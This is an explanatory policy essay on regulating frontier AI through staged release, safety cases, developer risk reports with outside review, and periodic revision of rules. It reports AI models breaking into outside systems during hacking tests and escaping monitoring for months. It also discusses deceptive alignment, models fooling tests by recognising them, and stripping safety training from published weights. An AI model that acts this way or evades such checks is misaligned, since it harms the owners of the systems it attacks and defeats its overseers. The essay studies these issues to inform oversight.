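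The bound also helps the regulator choose the size of the next stage. If that stage has m uses, the regulator should be prepared for up to 3m/n serious events on average. A stage as large as the last one could bring three, and one ten times as large could bring 30, which may be tolerable for billing mistakes but not for deaths.

A clean record in a pilot is almost no evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen later. If a catastrophe happened once in every 100 million uses, a pilot with a million uses would have a 99% chance of missing it, but it would happen about ten times in a billion uses. Road deaths are rare enough to cause a similar problem. A company whose cars had driven 250 million miles without a fatal crash could show only that their fatal crash rate was below 1.2 per 100 million miles, which is about the death rate on American roads.

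The formula assumes that somebody notices every serious event. If the regulator learns of only one in ten, the bound rises to 30/n. People usually notice a car crash, but a developer may never find out that its model helped a criminal.

It also assumes that the product stays the same and that the uses are independent. When a developer replaces the model, the old model's record is at best indirect evidence about the new model. The developer can compare the two versions on a fixed test, as Fibresolve's maker did, but a test of 300 cases reveals only common errors. The uses are no longer independent if an attacker discovers a trick that works every time and posts it online, and even a million earlier harmless uses wouldn't then predict how later ones will go.

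### Releasing a frontier model in stages

Developers already release some models gradually. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months and watched for misuse between releases. More recently Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release because of its hacking abilities. Defenders can use such a delay to fix their software before attackers get the model.

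A regulator could make staged release more systematic by borrowing from the rules for medical devices and cars. It could attach permission to particular conditions, as California did with freeways. An AI agent might start without internet access, then get a list of approved websites, and only later the open internet. If it misbehaved on the open internet, the regulator could withdraw only that access. A change plan could let the developer adjust filters and prompts between stages, but a new underlying model would have to start again from the first stage. The developer would need to send incident data in a fixed format at each stage, which the FDA couldn't require in Pre-Cert.

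*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a paper from the advocacy group SAFE AI Foundation, suggests that access should also depend on who the user is. Small teaching models would be open to everyone and more capable ones would require registration. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through a service that records what they do.

Vetting makes the early stages safer but also less informative. The developer keeps out the people most likely to misuse the model, so a good record among hospitals and universities is weak evidence of what criminals will do later. Hired attackers can reveal some of the misuse that vetted users don't attempt, though they may not think of everything that millions of strangers would try.

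Self-driving cars also spread slowly, because somebody has to build each one. Cruise had fewer than 1,000 when California suspended it. A developer can give a model to millions of people in a day, and every copy has the same flaws. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it just as fast, which is an advantage over cars. But an agent may have broken into someone else's system before the developer withdraws it.

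A unit of experience is hard to choose for a general-purpose model because requests vary in risk far more than miles on city streets do. One user might ask for a recipe and another for help attacking a power station. A popular model could pass a million uses within hours, with very few of them involving dangerous tasks. The regulator should count uses separately for each risky activity, such as writing code that runs without human review. For many of those activities, it would also have no human accident rate like the one Waymo uses for comparison.

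As in a sandbox, a newer model may be ready before the test of the old one ends. A developer could keep each stage to a few weeks, but some harms take longer to discover. Staged release also doesn't cover what the developer does with the model in-house before the first stage.

Publishing a model's weights can't be a stage in the same sense, because the regulator can't return to the previous stage. Toh and Jain point out that a developer hosting a model can monitor users, limit how much they use it, update safeguards and shut the model down, but loses all these powers over a downloaded copy, which anyone can modify. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's published Llama models for under $200 of computing. Regulators can therefore learn little about the versions people will use by testing the original model.

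A period of hosted use before publication would still reveal some faults, but it would test the model only with its safeguards on. Before allowing publication, a regulator would need to know what the model could do after a skilled person had removed those safeguards and trained it further for a harmful purpose. If the model might then help someone build a biological weapon, no amount of trouble-free hosted use would be enough to justify publication.

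## Requiring developers to make a safety case

Trials can't rule out a sufficiently rare catastrophe, so a regulator also needs to know why a developer thinks its model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

A safety case regime requires a company to work out what could go wrong with its system and argue that it has dealt with it, whereas under most safety rules the regulator decides which precautions are necessary. If the regulator rejects the argument, the company can't operate, even if nobody has shown that its system is dangerous. This suits an industry that understands its technology better than its regulator does, but it also rewards companies for writing persuasively.

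### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

On July 6, 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Fuel leaked and exploded, and 167 people died.

British rules at the time told oil companies in detail what to do. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp trace the rules to an onshore regime from the 1930s and explain that the rules encouraged companies to check boxes instead of studying the dangers of each platform. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990, chiefly that every operator should write a safety case for each installation. He also wanted to move enforcement from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated most other workplaces.

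Regulations followed in 1992. Operators had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, describe how they managed and audited safety, and show that they had made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". That standard requires every precaution whose cost isn't grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. After November 1995 it was an offence to run an installation without an approved case, as Hudson (1994) explains in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*. Operators originally had to resubmit their cases every three years.

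The "reasonably practicable" test lets the regime adapt without Parliament changing the law. When a better gas detector becomes affordable, for example, operators have to consider it. But according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, the regulator's acceptance of a safety case is a professional judgment and "does not mean that the installation is safe".

### Did accidents fall?

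The regulator's parent body published *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (Health and Safety Commission, 1995). According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, the evaluation estimated that the average worker's risk had fallen by about 70%, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. The estimate came from a sample of operators' own figures, so it mostly shows that companies calculated a lower risk after spending the money.

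Acheampong and colleagues studied oil and gas leaks on the platforms from 1995 to 2011. A leak of this kind started the Piper Alpha fire. After adjusting for each installation's age, type, location and water depth, they found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the whole period.

This is the best evidence available, and it is fairly weak. The leak records begin after the 1992 rules, so the study cannot compare leaks before and after the change, and it has no comparison group that stayed under the old rules. The downward trend was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included the oil price. The estimates for single years also weaken the case for the regime. Leaks in 2004 were about as common as in 1995, and nearly all the improvement came later, more than a decade after the rules began. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which is hard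 to believe and suggests a problem with the data or the model.

It is also hard to separate the effect of safety cases from the effect of new equipment. Oil & Gas Journal reports that carrying out all of Cullen's recommendations cost £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion, about 80% of it for hardware. Some of that hardware didn't need a safety case, since Britain had ordered emergency shutdown valves on pipelines through a conventional rule in 1989. The safety case regime probably helped, but nobody has shown by how much.

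### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The aircraft's safety case had been finished only the year before. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

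The official inquiry, the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), found that the contractor BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" in the safety case it wrote. The independent adviser supported the work without checking it properly. Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

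Haddon-Cave was therefore criticising how people had used safety cases more than the idea. But a regulator must expect some badly written cases, and this one had passed through a contractor, a ministry team and an adviser. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases short and calling them "risk cases" to make people more suspicious. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Cullen had made a similar point in a later inquiry into a rail crash, describing safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

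### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The top of the tree is a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. Smaller claims support it, and evidence, such as test results, sits at the bottom. Arguments link these levels by explaining why the evidence or smaller claims are enough to support the claim above them. Marie Buhl and colleagues add in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that a case must also specify its objective (how safe is safe enough) and its scope (which system, users and setting the argument covers).

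Suppose a developer wants to offer a small model to the public and argues that it can't give a novice meaningful help with a serious cyberattack. Arthur Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for this kind of argument in 2024. A simplified version might look like this:

- Main claim: for the next six months, novices who use this model will be hardly more likely to succeed at a serious cyberattack than novices with a search engine.
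  - The developer has identified the main ways a novice could carry out such an attack. Evidence: records of past attacks and interviews with investigators.
  - Each of those ways is at least as hard as a set of practice attacks. Evidence: ratings by security experts who don't work for the developer.
  - The model raises novices' success rate on the practice attacks by less than 5 percentage points. Evidence: a randomised trial.
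  - Nothing that users can add to the model within six months will change this. Evidence: tests with extra tools and further training.

The argument is that someone who can't manage an easy practice attack with the model's help won't manage a harder real one.

A reviewer can now question each part separately. Suppose 100 novices try the practice attacks with the model and another 100 try with a search engine, and four succeed with the model and three with the search engine. The difference is only 1 percentage point, but with groups this small the true difference could be as high as 6 points, so the trial doesn't support the claim. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper end would fall to about 3.5 points, and the trial would support the claim.

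### Attacking each branch

One weakness of the trial is that novices may prompt the model poorly, and someone may post much better prompts online a month later. The developer should therefore have its own experts write the best prompts they can for the novices to use, and leave a margin for techniques that nobody has discovered yet. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the improvements they studied, such as better prompting and tools, helped a finished model as much as training it with over five times the compute. Some helped as much as a twentyfold increase.

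New tools could undermine the claim about what users can add to the model's abilities. A model that explains how to scan a network is little use to someone who doesn't understand the explanation, but the same model can do the scan itself if it runs inside an agent program that can type commands. The developer can test the model with today's best agent software but not with next year's. Users can also combine models, for example by asking a stronger one for help with the one step that the developer's model can't do.

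Further training could also make the same claim false. A developer that runs the model only on its own computers can refuse to train it on hacking examples. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can do that training, so the developer should do it first and repeat the trial. A six-month limit also makes sense only if the developer can withdraw the model. A safety case for published weights has to hold for as long as people have copies, even against training methods that don't exist yet. Few arguments from inability could meet that standard unless the model is far below the dangerous level.

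The list of attacks may also be incomplete. If the developer considered only a lone novice with one copy of the model, it may have missed attacks that use a thousand copies to try different passwords or write convincing emails to every employee of a hospital.

These attacks show which events should end the case early:

| Event | Why the case no longer holds | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
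| A new prompting method gets the model through a practice attack it used to fail | The trial underestimated the model | Repeat the trial with the new method |
| The developer gives the model a web browser or a command line | The tests covered a less capable product | Withhold the tool until it has tested the combination |
| The developer lets customers train the model on their own data | Customers could teach it to hack | Train it on hacking examples and test it again |
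| Criminals use AI in an attack of a kind not on the list | The list was incomplete | Add the attack and test the model on it |
| The developer replaces the model | The evidence concerns a different system | Write a new case |

Even a well-tested case is less certain than it looks. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the four smaller claims, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four are true is only 0.9^4, or about 66%. If any claim is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a similar cyber case. They found it difficult, but the attempt helped them improve the case. The numbers may be most useful for deciding which doubt to investigate first.

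### Keeping the case up to date

A written case starts to go out of date as soon as the developer finishes it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy that borrows from a safety standard for self-driving cars. The developer gives each claim a measurable indicator with a set limit. In the example above, one indicator might be the number of practice attacks the model completes with the newest agent software. When an indicator passes its limit, software marks every claim that depends on it, and staff have to repair the argument or restrict the model.

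This connects the safety case to the rest of an adaptive regime, because incident reports and new test results automatically trigger a reassessment of whether the model is safe enough. A regulator could also see the indicators without waiting for the next full document.

But a dynamic case depends on monitoring, which can miss things for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the company didn't discover the fourth break-in, which happened in January, until August, while preparing files for METR. An indicator that counted known break-ins would have undercounted them for about seven months. Anthropic then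 scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### When the model is capable of harm

Developers can no longer make an argument like the one in the example if a model is as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview or Astra. They have to give some other reason why the model is safe.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that a model is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for systems much more capable than people, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The inability argument is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

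Developers can cite their safeguards to argue that the risk of people misusing a model is low. In an example that Clymer and colleagues worked out in 2025, hired attackers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how much effort they need. The developer then estimates how many real attackers would give up at that level of effort, and how much harm the rest could do. If attackers find a quicker way past the safeguards after release, the developer can recalculate the risk at once. It is hard to estimate how determined real attackers are, because a hired tester and a terrorist have very different reasons to continue.

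Arguments from trustworthiness are much less developed. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The developer trains it through debate, in which another copy of the AI points out flaws in its answers. The case needs four claims:

1. The AI has become good at the debate game.
2. An AI that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest in use.
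4. Its work can tolerate some errors.

Nobody has yet established the second claim, and the fourth rules out any job where one mistake could be catastrophic. The sketch is still valuable because it sets out what researchers would have to prove.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British research centre for safe AI, tries to rebuild such sketches with methods from older safety-critical industries. Its case study combines deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's goals, with the ability to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This combination is sensible because a deceptive model is much more dangerous if it also has that ability.

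### Developers' risk reports

Risk reports are the closest thing to a safety case that developers now produce. Anthropic published the first in October 2025, as practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models acting on their own at "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal review and one by METR accompanied the report. Its conclusion was also meant to hold for later models, within stated limits.

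The report that Anthropic published in August 2026 runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. Its rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", as a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show that the section on misalignment is built much like a safety case, from eight main claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they are hiding.
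2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations should cause little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situational misalignment.
6. They are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affects everything.
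7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The third claim rests on four smaller claims, which Anthropic rates only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", yet together they are supposed to make hidden misalignment "very unlikely". That works if the four kinds of evidence are independent. If two checks would each miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time, both will miss it 9% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% of the time when the same thing fools both, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. In that case, the second check adds nothing. METR (2026) raised this worry about tests in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

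### METR's review of the August report

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models as of July was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

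METR accepted the conclusion but not most of the argument. Because a safety case regime puts the burden of proof on the company, a regulator could reasonably have rejected this case or accepted it only for a short time. An argument that depends on a model's limited ability also goes out of date quickly. At the current pace, AI time horizons grew by more than three quarters between mid-July, when these models were current, and the day METR published its review.

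METR calls the review "relatively lightweight", and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without checking the data behind it. METR expected later reviews to have different terms. Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it has no veto over the risk analysis by the METR staff who now work inside the company, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

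METR's reviews of another section, on AI that automates AI research, followed a similar pattern. In May, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about that risk. METR then got much deeper access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

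The August report also shows why the evidence in a safety case needs regular checks. Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its earlier rating for that risk. A regulator that had accepted the earlier case would have relied on a protection that was partly missing.

Nobody outside a company has to accept its risk report before the company can continue, so these reports still lack the essential part of the British regime. The same is true of the reports companies send to the EU's AI Office, although the Commission can act on those later.

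### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook signs that it isn't, as the Nimrod case illustrates. AI companies face the same temptation. After the break-ins by Claude models, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later abandoned that position, according to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration was real and explains how the models reached the internet, but it doesn't explain why they attacked what they found there.

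Clymer and colleagues suggest that a second team should write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. Haddon-Cave's change of name had a similar purpose. A regulator could also require the developer to list, for each claim, the strongest known objection and the result that would make the developer abandon the claim. Outside review helps too. After METR criticised the report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised it and METR reviewed the new version.

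Ordinary testing has the same bias, and a safety case at least requires the company to write down its reasoning so that others can find gaps in it.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A safety case needs a definition of "safe enough". As a rough limit, Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year as the most that workers should normally face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Even below these limits, companies have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

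AI has no agreed equivalent. Anthropic's "low" and "very low" are useful for comparing one report with the next, but two reviewers could agree on "low" and have very different numbers in mind. Limits for individual workers also don't transfer well to an event that might kill millions of people at once. And even if every company stays within its own limit, the combined risk can be large. If five developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be about 5%. A government would have to set a limit for the whole industry and then divide it among developers.

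A regulator that allows a model without stating a limit on risk has still accepted some level of risk, and nobody can tell what it is. This is a reason not to dismiss safety cases as premature, as some people do. Legislators could start with limits for narrower outcomes that evaluators can measure, such as how much a model raises novices' success rate in a trial. The "reasonably practicable" test would also be useful before anyone agrees on a numerical limit, because a regulator can ask why a company hasn't adopted a precaution that its rival uses.

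### Who would review the cases?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from such work under the rules for accountants.

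The complaint about authority is correct, and METR can't fix it, because only a law could let a reviewer's rejection stop a company. The complaint about independence is harder to settle. Nearly everyone who understands frontier models well has worked at these companies or knows people who do, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude many of the few competent reviewers. METR did criticise Anthropic's evidence three times in 2026, which is some reassurance.

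The staff shortage may be the most manageable of these problems. HSE had to judge a case for every fixed and mobile installation in British waters, while a frontier AI regulator would deal with a handful of companies. But AI cases would be long and would need renewing every few months instead of every three years. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude. AI reviewers could save labour by checking figures and looking for contradictions, but a model shouldn't make the final judgement on whether it can be trusted.

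Standard templates would save more time, since reviewers could go straight to what had changed. They would also make it easier to fill in a case without thinking, as happened with the Nimrod. The regulator could standardise the parts that should be the same for every company, such as how to report a trial, and require each company to write its own account of what could go wrong. Reviewers could then spend most of their time on that account and question the engineers who wrote it.

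## Revising the rules as evidence comes in

METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI model completes half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months. Over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

At the current rate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows about 1.8-fold between quarterly reviews, 10-fold between yearly ones and 100-fold in two years. The best public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, a regulator who checks once a year will next see models that can handle about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

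A review also takes time to have any effect. Suppose reviews are T months apart, a new danger is equally likely to appear at any point between them, and changing the rule takes another r months. The average delay is then

T/2 + r

With yearly reviews and a six-month procedure for changing rules, the average delay between new evidence and a revised rule is 12 months. Quarterly reviews cut the delay to 7.5 months. The procedure takes up six of those months, so reviewing even more often would barely help, and the regulator would have to shorten the procedure to cut the delay much further.

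The time horizon measures ability on certain tasks, mostly in software. Risk also depends on who can use a model, what it tends to do, how good its safeguards are and how well its possible victims protect themselves. A tenfold increase in the time horizon may add little danger if defenders gain as much as attackers do, while a much smaller increase may add a lot if it lets a model finish an attack that used to fail at the last step. Growth in the time horizon is therefore a reason to check the rules often, but not a way to predict what the checks will find.

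### Six ways to change a rule

Legislators can plan for revision in several ways. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Method | Speed | Who is accountable | Openness to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Slow if the change needs a new law | Legislators | High, on a date everyone knows |
| Sunset clause | Fixed date | Legislators | High, because opponents only have to block renewal |
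| Power to amend a threshold | Months | Officials, subject to legislators' objections | Moderate, and focused on a few numbers |
| Reissued codes and standards | Months for a code, often years for a standard | Mostly experts and companies | High, and hard for the public to see |
| Yearly recommendations | At least as long as passing a bill | Legislators | High, because ignoring a report is easy |
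| Stricter rules that start after a stated event | Fast once the event happens | Legislators, in advance | Low at the time, but high during drafting |

Schrepel found that the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and broader matters such as governance and enforcement every four years. Four years is more than 13 doublings at the current pace. Of the eight EU digital laws Schrepel examined, only the Digital Services Act gives regulators anything close to continuous data from companies, so officials usually learn about problems from periodic reports.

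A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. The AI Act has a milder version for the Commission's power to amend the compute threshold. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) objects. The default matters because busy legislators often do nothing.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission change the training compute threshold of 10^25 operations or add benchmarks as technology develops. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this to six. While the Commission waited, AI models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete) would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2.

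The Commission has been slow to use the power. It planned to brief governments in September 2025 on updating the threshold for "systemic" AI models (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

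France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to show that a model over the threshold isn't a systemic risk. A higher threshold would exclude many models no longer near the frontier. But raising it to 10^26 would end the presumption for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, and the Commission would have to designate them individually. The Commission would do better to add a capability benchmark at the same time, which Article 51(3) allows.

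Codes and standards are supposed to be easier to update than laws. This is largely true of the EU's Code of Practice, but not of its formal standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August, according to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. They published the first standard in October 2026. The Commission hadn't yet requested any for general-purpose models.

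California has moved towards a weaker way of updating its AI rules. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, with the old threshold staying in force until the agency acted. Under SB 53, the state's technology department only recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature has to pass a bill to adopt them.

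Event-based rules take effect quickly once the event happens, but people have to agree that it has happened. In 2025 the Commission proposed to start the AI Act's high-risk rules a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but legislators have to guess when the standards will be ready.

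*Adaptive Regulation: Instrument Choice for Policy Learning over Time*, by Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, distinguishes automatic adjustment, which follows a formula set in advance, from discretionary adjustment, which officials make after weighing new evidence. A formula suits a quantity that regulators already know how to measure, such as how many months' notice to give as progress speeds up. A formula would not have helped when ChatGPT made the AI Act's original categories obsolete. A frontier AI law needs formulas for routine changes, but it also needs to let officials revise the rules when something unexpected happens.

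### What American agencies can change

In the United States, a federal agency can usually change a regulation faster than Congress can change a law. It publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers the important ones and issues a final rule. This still often takes a year or more, and the agency can act only within the powers Congress has given it.

Starting in 1984, courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law as long as it was reasonable, a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, lists both the ruling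 and the major questions doctrine as obstacles to updating a definition quickly.

Suppose Congress imposed duties on "the most capable AI models" without defining them. An agency sets the line at 10^26 operations and later adds a capability score to catch efficient models. A developer covered by the new test then sues. Before 2024, the agency had to show only that its reading of the law was reasonable, but now it could lose because the judge prefers a different reading.

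Congress can avoid most of this problem by passing a law that directs the agency to define the term, lists the factors it should consider, and requires regular updates. *Loper Bright* left room for explicit delegation, and a court would then mainly check whether the agency had stayed within its instructions and explained its decision. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had a similar structure. It described dangerous models in general terms, set an initial numerical threshold, and instructed the Commerce Department to replace that threshold and keep the new one current. But the order was not a law, and the next president revoked it.

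### How planned revision has fared

US Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered agencies to review their old rules. McCray and colleagues found a public account of the results only for Bush's 90-day review in 1992, and one of Bush's advisers later found it hard to identify any specific changes that review had produced.

Only five of the 32 initiatives the researchers examined counted as planned adaptation. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that an agency had kept any of them. Wansley (2016) argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* that outdated rules survive partly because agencies have incentives not to act, regulated companies pressure them, and other work seems more urgent.

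In all five successes, one group assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule. Aviation investigators, for example, work separately from the officials who certify aircraft. This makes it harder for officials to adjust the science to fit a decision they have already made. Pressure for planned revision in these cases also tended to come from outside the agencies, often from Congress.

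Regular reviews also need reliable funding. American nutrition guidelines used to get a review about every five years, but after the programme lost its core funding in 1995, reviews happened only when enough sponsors joined to fund them. A 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed money from nine government agencies. An AI law should therefore fund its reviews in advance, perhaps through the fees it charges developers.

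The particulate standard, the best example of careful revision, also had the most at stake. By one estimate, controlling particulates accounted for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. This suggests that governments can organise careful revision when a subject is important enough, which is encouraging for frontier AI. But research on soot progressed slowly enough for a five-year cycle to keep up, and research on AI may not.

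### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) is the largest revision of an AI law so far. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Rules start August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
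| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it is sufficient | Companies must support its development |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |

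The Omnibus didn't postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them in August as planned. The delay therefore mostly helped companies that sell or use AI for particular jobs. Legislators attributed the delay to missing standards and to member states that hadn't set up their regulators. These were real problems, but they concerned Europe's readiness to apply the rules, and nobody had found that the risks were smaller than expected.

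Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only postponed its excessive demands on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes more favourably, as help for companies that keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo is right that the delay doesn't settle whether the rules are too strict. To judge that, legislators would need evidence from companies that had followed the rules, and the delay means there will be none until after the rules start in December 2027.

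The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system that goes on sale before the rules start doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years. Most AI products change often enough to lose this exemption eventually, but the exemption still gives companies a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

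The new ban is a better example of learning from evidence. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to flood the social network X with sexualised images of real people. EU legislators responded by adding a ban to a bill already in progress, and it took effect about 11 months after the scandal. That is quick for EU law, but the speed depended on having a suitable bill to amend.

### The federal override of state laws

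In the United States, the main dispute is over who makes and revises the rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried to limit state regulation by executive order instead, directing federal officials to challenge state laws in court and use funding conditions against them.

The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC is right about the executive order, because a president can have state laws challenged in court, but overriding one takes an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised.

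On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the override would apply to state laws on AI development, and that the draft would require audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

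As of December 2026, the state laws on frontier AI remain in force, and Congress has not overridden them. Democrats will take control of both houses in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the election could lead to a federal standard.

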